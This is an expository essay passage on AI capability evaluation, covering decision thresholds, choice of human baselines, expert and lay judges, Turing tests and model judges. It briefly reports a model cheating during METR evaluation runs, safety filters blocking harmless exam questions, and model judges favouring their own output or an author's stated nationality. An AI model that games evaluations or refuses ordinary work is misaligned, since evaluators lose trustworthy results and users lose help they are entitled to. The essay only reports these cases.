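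Decision theory turns Rudner's point into a rule. Let *p* be the probability, in the light of the evidence, that a model has a certain capability. This is different from the model's success rate. An evaluator could be 95% sure that a model succeeds on at least 80% of tasks of some kind. A false yes means acting as if the capability is present when it is absent, and a false no is the reverse. If a correct verdict costs nothing, then

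expected cost of acting as if it is present = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false yes

expected cost of acting as if it is absent = *p* × cost of a false no

The first is smaller when

*p* > cost of a false yes / (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no)

Suppose the evidence gives a 30% probability that a model can find serious security holes in commercial software without help. A security company is deciding whether to stop paying human testers. Relying on a model that lacks the ability would cost it $900,000 in damage to clients, and keeping testers it doesn't need would cost $100,000. The company should rely on the model only if the probability that it has the ability is above 900,000 / (900,000 + 100,000), or 90%. At 30%, it should act as if the model can't do the job.

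The model's developer has to decide whether to add safeguards against criminal use. Needless safeguards would cost $1 million, and releasing a capable model without them would cause $19 million of harm. The developer should therefore add safeguards if the probability that the model has the ability is above 1/20, or 5%, as it is here. Both organisations have the same evidence and assign the same probability, so their decisions differ only because their mistakes have different costs.

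The threshold also determines who bears the burden of proof, which falls on anyone who says the model can do the task when the threshold is 90%, and on anyone who says it can't when the threshold is 5%.

#### When a danger cannot be ruled out

Several AI developers have safety frameworks, policies that specify the safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous capabilities. In practice, developers have sometimes put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks when it released ChatGPT agent two months later.

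This approach has become more demanding as models have improved. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks a dangerous ability, but one that passes every available test might have almost any level of ability above what those tests measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that, for a harder test, having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone tested a model. If evaluators cannot afford such tests, developers that follow the rule will apply safeguards to more models that don't need them. Safeguards can block harmless requests, as happened on Humanity's First Exam, where safety filters blocked answers to harmless questions, though only for Anthropic's models.

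#### Whether values belong in the measurement

Many scientists would object that an evaluator's job is to find out what a model can do, not to weigh the consequences of acting on the answer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed this objection in 1956. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, because a single finding can serve many purposes and no one threshold would suit them all. For example, an evaluator who announced only "it can't" would have given the security company the right advice but the developer the wrong advice.

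Some evaluators already partly do this. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) says it is uncertain but thinks it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A regulator can apply its own threshold to "unlikely", but a number would be easier to use, since one reader may take the word to mean 30% and another 3%.

Rudner anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 30%, and has to decide when there is enough evidence for that too. But the scientist can report a range or describe the remaining doubts, which weakens this reply. Douglas's argument is harder to answer. Before METR could estimate any probability for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to decide how to treat the runs in which the model cheated, and Kelly and colleagues had to decide whether a refusal was a failure. An evaluator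 can leave some of these decisions to the reader by publishing results under both rules, but nobody can do this for every borderline case.

Douglas also limits the role of values. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence an evaluator demands, but they are not evidence. The money a developer would lose if its model were dangerous is no reason to think the model is safer, and an evaluator's fear of the model is no reason to mark a failed attempt as a success.

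## Which humans the model is compared with

Evaluators can avoid inventing a pass mark by using a human baseline, the measured performance of a chosen group of people on the same tasks. If accountants get 60% of a set of questions right, a model that gets 62% has, in a sense, reached human level. But that verdict depends heavily on who is in the group.

### Five meanings of "human level"

Suppose that 5% of all adults, 20% of adults with a degree and 60% of accountants would correctly answer a question about how a company should record a lease in its accounts. If three accountants answer separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The chance that at least two are right, enough for the correct answer to win a vote, is 65%. A team that discusses the question might do better than the vote if whoever knows the answer can persuade the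 others.

A model that answers correctly 62% of the time then scores far above the average adult and the average graduate, and about the same as the average accountant. It scores slightly below the majority vote of three accountants, and far below the best attempt among the three.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) collected real figures of this kind for a linguistics task. People and models read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, one particular person, or anyone of a certain kind, as in "a driver should check their mirrors". Most of the 73 people were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

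| People | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers without such expertise | 69.0% |
| Best-scoring half of the students and self-described experts, after screening for inattention | 78.5% |
| Seven students with good results in linguistics | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and self-described experts | 86.2% |
| Best individual | 95.7% |

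The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, beating every group and all but one person. A model that scored 80% would have beaten only the first three of the six rows.

Crowdworkers who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't, probably because the recruitment site's category was too vague, so the label "expert" in a report may mean very little. The people without expertise don't represent the average adult either, since all the participants were women aged 20 to 27. Hartmann chose them because research suggests that young women are especially familiar with newer uses of "they".

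The best individual score also partly reflects luck, because each person judged only 48 comments. If all 73 people had a 70% chance of judging each comment correctly, the top scorer would still be expected to reach about 85%. The actual top scorer did much better, so skill must have played a part. But Kimi K3 was the best of more than 40 combinations of model and prompt, so comparing it with the average person favours the models.

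When a model is compared with teams of people, the result can depend on how the teams' scores are combined. In 2025, Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists to attempt 23 problems from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours with internet access. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19% of the problems and o4-mini, then a leading model, solved 22%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved raises the human score to 35%. No single team solved much more than a quarter of the problems, and the combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem where the model had one. The average is probably too low, though, because no team had a specialist in every field.

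Epoch AI also estimated how people would do on the whole benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty, by reweighting the results. This gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the combined team. But the same method gave 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human estimates deserve little confidence.

### How baselines go wrong

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. Many baselines used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit. Some tested people and models on different sets of questions, or reported scores without indicating their uncertainty. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators define the population they want to compare with, calculate in advance how many people they need, recruit people who represent that population, give them proper incentives,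 and report the details.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares models with three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Separate scores for each group are more informative than a single "human" score. But if individual scores in a group vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the group's average is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 2 points would take about 100 people per group. The full benchmark also has over 14,000 questions, far too many for a person to answer, so participants answered a sample of 153, balanced by difficulty.

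Many reports don't contain enough detail to check the human comparison. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, examined 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit.

They then showed how much these details can matter by giving people 960 such questions under different conditions. When participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 67% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81%. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people in the first condition and only 6 did in the second. Few evaluators would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as their baseline, so the gap between these two conditions overstates the problem. But even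 when people could look for as long as they liked, reading the question first raised their accuracy by five points.

Published human baselines can be hard to reproduce. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, the published human score is 99%, but participants in Kang and colleagues' study reached at most 61%. The two scores come from different questions and answer formats, and Kang and colleagues' participants could not zoom in. A model that scored 80% would look much worse than people if compared with the first score, but much better if compared with the second.

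In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that people need elicitation as much as models do. Even suitable experts will score below their ability if they are short of time, lack their usual tools or have no reason to try hard, making the model look more capable and more dangerous than it is. Under the standard, evaluators should therefore report how many people took part, what qualified them, how the evaluators recruited them, how much time and help they had, how long they actually spent and what motivated them.

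Baselines can also be too high. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam* to four people, who got 80.3% of the answers right. They removed any question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and later trimmed the set further. The exam's human score of 91% comes from the same people's answers to the remaining questions, so it could not have been below 75%. Four new people would probably do slightly worse, since some questions were kept only because the first four happened to get them right. The filter suits the exam's purpose, but the resulting score is not an estimate of how well people do on simple questions in general.

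### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues want to replace these convenient groups with the whole world population. Their scheme rates questions on 18 kinds of demand, and they propose to define how hard each level is for people by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it.

They start from five tests with published human results:

- PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, in 57 countries in the edition they used.
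- TIMSS tests mathematics and science in children of about 10 and 14.
- ICAR is a free set of reasoning tests. Most of the people in its main sample of 97,000 were students, and about three quarters lived in the United States.
- UK Biobank, a health study of British adults aged 40 to 69, includes a two-minute reasoning test.
- ReliabilityBench has answers from 189 people in Britain and the United States.

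None of these samples represents the world's population, so the researchers use a language model to adjust the results. In one PISA question, for example, students had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his stride, and 19% succeeded. The researchers give the model the question, that success rate and a description of the students. They ask it to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly, taking into account differences in age, schooling and health, and how much people forget after leaving school.

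The estimate becomes a level through the formula

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

- *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly.
- *B* is the base, the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next.
- *L* is the level of the question.

With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Suppose that 10% of graduates but only 1% of all people can solve a problem. The problem is at level 1 if the reference group is graduates and at level 2 if it is everyone. An evaluator could say that a model that solves such problems does what one graduate in ten can do, or what one person in a hundred can. With a base of 5, the two levels would be 1.43 and 2.86.

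An evaluator who had tested only graduates would have no data on everyone else and would have to guess their success rate. If graduates make up 8% of the population, the graduates who succeed are 0.8% of all people. For 1% of all people to succeed, about one in 460 non-graduates must also succeed. If the true figure for non-graduates were one in 100, about 1.7% of all people would succeed, and the level would be 1.76 instead of 2. The effect of the mistake is fairly small because the level is logarithmic.

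#### How good the estimates are

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller extrapolation. They gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as the participants from one country, and asked them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. They also recorded how far the subgroup's own rate was from the overall rate, which is the error an evaluator would make without any adjustment.

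| | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the true rates. On ICAR, the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, they did no better than leaving the numbers unadjusted, and they were clearly worse at identifying which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues think better models may solve this problem.

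The failures on TIMSS were also concentrated in certain countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance from the models' training data. But they grouped the countries by how well the method had worked, so some difference between the groups was bound to appear, and Finland fits the explanation less well than Egypt does. Still, most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best.

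With the adjusted figures, Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for each kind of demand, including about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes, 5 for knowledge, and only 1.3 for spatial reasoning. By the formula, about one person in 1,000 could meet a level-2 demand for volume, compared with one in 26 for knowledge. A model at level 2 on both scales would therefore be far more unusual by human standards on volume than on knowledge. After the correction, current models compared better with people on knowledge than on other abilities. Some of the bases are unreliable, though. The scale for understanding other people's minds had so few hard questions that its difficulty appeared to fall as the level rose.

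#### The risk of asking a model about people

Romero and colleagues defend using a language model to estimate human performance, even when the purpose is to judge language models. This may seem circular, but they argue that any unit of measurement has to be based on something. For example, the average human foot can serve as a unit of length, and people can then use that unit to measure feet as well as everything else.

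This is a good defence of the scale as a unit. If an estimate is wrong but everyone uses the same one, models can still be compared with each other. But it doesn't support the claim that a model does what only one person in a hundred can do, because that claim is about people and is false if the estimate is wrong. The models may also have seen some of these public tests and their results in training. If they have, their success on ICAR is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new test.

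As Romero and colleagues acknowledge, a model can reach "human level" more easily on this scale than on one based on healthy, educated adults, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia. This would be true even if the estimate were perfect. Most practical decisions don't involve a choice between a model and a randomly selected person.

### The groups in three current proposals

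Other recent proposals choose narrower groups, for reasons that follow from what each is trying to find out.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It proposes comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The sample is meant to be broad enough to cover the whole range of human ability, but it is limited to adults with this schooling because real-world tasks call on knowledge and skills that usually develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education.

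They would then report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the people in each area, but it would not resemble an average person. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of areas had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in every area. About as many would be below it in every area, and everyone else would have a mix of scores above and below it.

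In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with "a well-educated adult". They model their tests on those that psychologists use for people, because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They deliberately avoid comparing AI with the combined knowledge of all well-educated people, because they want to define a human-level mind, not a system that could replace a whole economy.

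*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this definition for specifying its reference class precisely, which seems too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas tested, and that "well-educated" doesn't mean having a degree. Many people who are well educated in the ordinary sense would presumably score below 100%, so a model could match most of them and still fall short of the definition. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

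*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a much higher human baseline. It measures how well a model designs experiments in AI research and interprets the results, to help forecast how fast AI could speed up its own development. The relevant comparison is therefore with researchers, and Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 with experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two researchers attempted each of the eight tasks, after paid time to read up on the field, and the best attempt became the baseline.

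A model's score is the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempt.

Comparing the model with the best expert attempt is a severe standard, since the model's score is an average over six runs per task. The standard also gets harder as more people attempt each task. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54. With ten experts per task, the model's 2.3 would therefore probably have been lower, even with the same model and equally skilled experts. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the figure depends on the skill of the people they recruited.

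### Whether people are the right yardstick

Some people object to comparing models with any of these groups, because a model's strengths and weaknesses are too unlike a person's. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model from 2025, full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%. A person with those results would be an able mathematician with severe amnesia, which can't be inferred from the total. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for AI and that AI may have cognitive processes that people lack. Tests drawn from human psychology could easily miss those processes.

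People and models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. In Kang and colleagues' study, each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when the people had read the question first and had unlimited time. For the stronger models, about three quarters of these questions came from three of the ten tests, including V\*. A person's overall score would be a poor guide to which questions such a model would get wrong.

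Romero and colleagues reply that people still need the comparison because it helps them judge when AI could take over a task. Policymakers and the public already have a sense of what humans can and cannot do, but not of what a score of 62 on an unfamiliar scale means. McCaslin and colleagues add that human performance is a steadier reference point than the latest model. If developers only compare each new model with the previous one, each step may look small while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

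The objection is strong against a single overall "human level", but much weaker against a comparison on a particular task, where a firm might choose between a person and a model. Reporting results area by area, as both AGI proposals recommend, partly addresses the objection.

Even on a single task, though, matching people's accuracy may not make a model reliable. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time and the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, between 14% and 26%, so even the best model, which beat the experts, got about three predictions in four wrong. The experts were also better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about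 80% on those they considered most predictable, whereas the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their ratings. A laboratory that acted only on predictions for the outcomes rated most predictable would therefore do well with the experts and badly with the models, despite their similar average accuracy.

The people a model is compared with should depend on the decision the comparison will inform. A company that may use a model in place of a junior analyst needs scores from junior analysts. GDPval, which is about paid work, similarly uses experienced professionals. A regulator who fears that a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon needs scores from both amateurs and experts, because the danger depends on how much the model could narrow the gap between them.

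## Who judges: experts, lay people and other models

In GDPval, an expert grader compares a model's work with a professional's and says which is better. Competent judges would nearly always agree about a sum, but they agree much less about a story, a report or a conversation, so a verdict on a model can depend on who judges it.

### Experts and ordinary readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 trained writers compete with three language models. Almost all the writers had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing in the United States. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Alice Munro and Haruki Murakami, with three writers for each author. For each passage, the writer received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the required content. GPT-4o,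 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same material. Each model wrote one passage per author, which made 150 pairs of human and model passages.

The writers also served as expert judges, but none judged their own work. The other judges were 131 lay people with a college education. The judges did not know where a passage came from. Three experts and five lay judges read each pair, and the majority in each group decided which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

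In a second round, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the books of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They then compared its passages with the human-written ones for those authors.

| Pairs in which the majority preferred the AI passage | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, models with a prompt only | 17% | 56% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned model | 62% | 69% |
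| Closeness to the style, models with a prompt only | 28% | 47% |
| Closeness to the style, fine-tuned model | 81% | 80% |

From the first round, an evaluator who asked only the experts would have concluded that models wrote much worse than trained writers, while one who asked only the lay judges would have concluded that they wrote about as well, since 56% of 150 pairs is close enough to half to be chance. Fine-tuning largely removed this disagreement by making the experts judge the models' writing more favourably. The second round also used fewer authors and only one model, which may explain some of the 45-point swing, but probably not most of it.

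Lay judges and experts gave different reasons for their choices. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences, had unbearably long ones. The experts wrote more about point of view and imagery, and they objected when a passage explained too much.

The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did. On writing quality, kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 for the lay judges. A majority vote of five lay judges is therefore a poor guide to which passage a sixth would prefer. Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that complex, subjective tasks need expert judges. But the experts' agreement doesn't show that they are right, because people who trained on similar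 courses may share a taste. After learning that they had preferred AI passages, some experts doubted their own criteria. One said they had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate models' answers over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. They often failed to distinguish criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, the raters relied more on how well an answer was written, and let mistakes through when the prose was good.

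### What a label does

Chakrabarty and Dhillon hid the origin of each passage because people tend to judge work differently when they think a machine made it. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments on art with 1,708 participants in total. People liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as AI-made. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

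Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found a similar effect with poems in 2024. They showed 696 people poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. They told some readers that AI had written the poems, told others that a person had, and told the rest nothing. Readers rated poems lower when they believed AI had written them. Yet on average they rated the imitations above the real poems.

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can write should not tell the judges whether a person or a model wrote each text. A reader might reasonably value a love poem less after learning that nobody in love wrote it, but that judgement is about the poem's origin, and the words are the same either way.

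### The Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. The result always reflects the judges as well as the machine, because a machine that fools one group may not fool another.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator talk to a person and a model side by side for five minutes. The interrogators were undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and people recruited online. When a prompt told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 56% with the persona and 38%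 without it. Bergen's explanation is that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do it.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have picked it about half the time, so the conversations must have contained some clue that they misread. The model matched their idea of a person better than the real people did, partly by making humanlike mistakes. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

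#### When the clues are there but people miss them

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate two reasons why a judge might fail to tell a machine from a person. There may be no difference in their writing, in which case no judge could do better than chance, or there may be a difference that this judge fails to use. To find out which, the researchers asked people and GPT models to explain short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. They then showed judges one human and one AI answer to the same story and asked them to find either the AI's answer or the human's.

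A simple statistical model could tell human answers from AI answers by features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers were more like a person's but still contained plenty of clues. The scores below show how well the judges used these clues. Zero means that a judge could not tell the answers apart, and a negative score means that the judge was systematically wrong.

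| Judge | Answers judged | Asked to find the AI | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Human and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whichever one it was asked to find. Since its own answers were usually longer, this helped it on one task and badly hurt its results on the other. GPT-5 did well on both tasks, and far better than people who judged the same answers. In a test of this kind, GPT-5 would come much closer to passing if people judged it than if it judged itself.

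#### Skill and time

Some people are much better than others at recognising model-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked readers whether a person or a model had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article.

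Experience made less difference in conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments, notes that interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. A five-minute chat, in which a typical interrogator sent about four messages, contains much less text than an article. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better than others at finding GPT-5's answer but no better at finding the human one. They may have learned what AI writing looks like but nothing new about how people write.

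The format of the test also affects how accurately people can tell a model from a person. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave a small Llama model two versions of the test. In the simple version, people talked to one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, they took an attention quiz, then talked to a person and the model side by side for five minutes. They also earned a bonus for a correct answer. With a persona prompt, accuracy was 44% in the simple version and 71% in the enhanced one. Without the prompt, it was 68% and 93%.

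Each group had only 29 to 41 verdicts, and so many things changed at once that it is impossible to tell how much the extra time contributed. The two versions also measure accuracy differently. In the simple version the partner was always the model, so a suspicious person who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. That habit would not help in the enhanced version, where one partner was always human.

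Other evidence on whether more time helps judges is mixed. Rahimov and colleagues cite a test without a time limit in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. But UC San Diego reports that models also passed as human in a replication with 15-minute conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked out real group discussions from simulated ones in 61% of cases, and the length of the discussion had no significant overall effect. More time probably helps only judges who know what to ask.

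The San Diego students did slightly better than the online group, perhaps because they could test local knowledge by asking about campus life. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish language and culture would give judges a similar advantage, but 17 of the 36 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. A moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed in so few games, but Finnish clearly did not expose the model.

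### Guessing the rest from a few answers

Most people judge a model by asking it a few questions and guessing from the answers what else it can do, without ever running a formal test. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then estimated again. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

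For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. When it did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's expectations. Seeing a model fail an easy question also made people doubt that it could answer a hard one, but seeing it answer the easy question correctly did little to raise their expectations.

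These are sensible rules for judging people. Someone who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly do basic calculus, because people have to learn the basics first. Models can succeed at a task and still fail at an easier or similar one. Llama 2, for instance, worked out an economic quantity from figures for income and spending but got a line of plain arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical story.

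Vafa and colleagues show that such surprises can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users of the first soon notice its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second see it do advanced calculus and trust it with everything. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the second model gets a third of them wrong.

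Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They estimated how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight models. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, for users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely than not to be right. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, but the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The expectations also came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people deciding when to use GPT-4.

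People also misjudge how models choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user in a series of decisions. On average, their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

People who use a model at work can still misjudge how much it helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Because they did each task only once, they could not compare how long it took with and without AI.

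METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, used newer tools and suggested a speed-up. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Many programmers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. The first trial is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed, but it is still good evidence that users can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

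### Models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use a language model as the judge. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, question the assumptions behind this practice. Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's. This correlation supports the model judge only if the human scores measured the right thing, and researchers often change the criteria when they replace people with a model. In one popular set of news summaries, people had rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Of three later papers that used models as raters, only one gave the model the original definition of fluency. Some also asked for scores from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or had the model rate each summary separately.

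How well a model judge agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. In the first round of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, lay majorities preferred the AI passage in 84 of the 150 pairs and expert majorities in 26, so the two groups must have disagreed on at least 58. A model judge that always sided with the lay majority would look perfect to a researcher who compared it with lay readers, but very poor to one who compared it with experts.

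A model may also favour its own work. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested four models for this bias in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. The models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics, and each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement. When no source was given, the models mostly agreed with all the statements, and two of them, Mistral and o3-mini, agreed slightly more with their own.

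A model that gives its own work a higher score is not necessarily biased, because the work may be better. On how to organise healthcare, Grok 2 gave its own statements 90% and the other models' statements 94% to 95%. Two of the other models also gave Grok's statements lower scores, so the difference probably came from the statements themselves. An evaluator needs an independent judgement of quality, as Hong had, to measure self-preference.

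Germani and Spitale also told the models who had written a statement, often falsely. Three of the four models agreed less on average when told that they had written it themselves. All four agreed less when told that the author was "a person from China". Agreement from DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese, fell by 6 points across all topics and by 24 points on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", and its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. These ratings measured agreement with political opinions. A judge marking code might be less sensitive to the author's name, but names are easy to remove.

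Evaluators should also be careful with the reasons a model gives for its verdicts. GPT-5 was an excellent judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People were worse at telling the answers apart but better at describing what had guided their choices.

### Whether there is a fact for judges to find

Two judges may disagree because one is mistaken, but some philosophers think they may also disagree because the answer depends partly on the interpreter. The best-known view of this kind is Daniel Dennett's. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and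 desires, in the only sense that matters, if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations.

There are still limits on what observers can claim to see. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. For example, listing a row of 10,000 black or white dots takes 10,000 bits. If the row is striped in blocks of ten, apart from 100 stray dots, an observer can instead state the rule and the positions of the exceptions, at about 14 bits each. That takes roughly 1,400 bits, so by this test the stripes are real whether or not anyone notices them. But a second observer might use a more complicated rule with fewer exceptions. Both descriptions would be much shorter than the list, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which was the true one.

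In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein asked whether attributing beliefs and desires to a language model helps predict what it does, and whether the model has internal states that represent the world. They argued that models meet the conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

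Realists object that Dennett confuses the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. The intentional stance would predict its replies very well, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. The list would be far too long for anyone to build the machine, but Block meant the example to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

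Suppose two competent judges disagree about whether a model is adding or recalling sums it has seen. As in Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, Dennett and the realist would both begin by giving the model new sums and would side with the judge whose account better predicted the answers.

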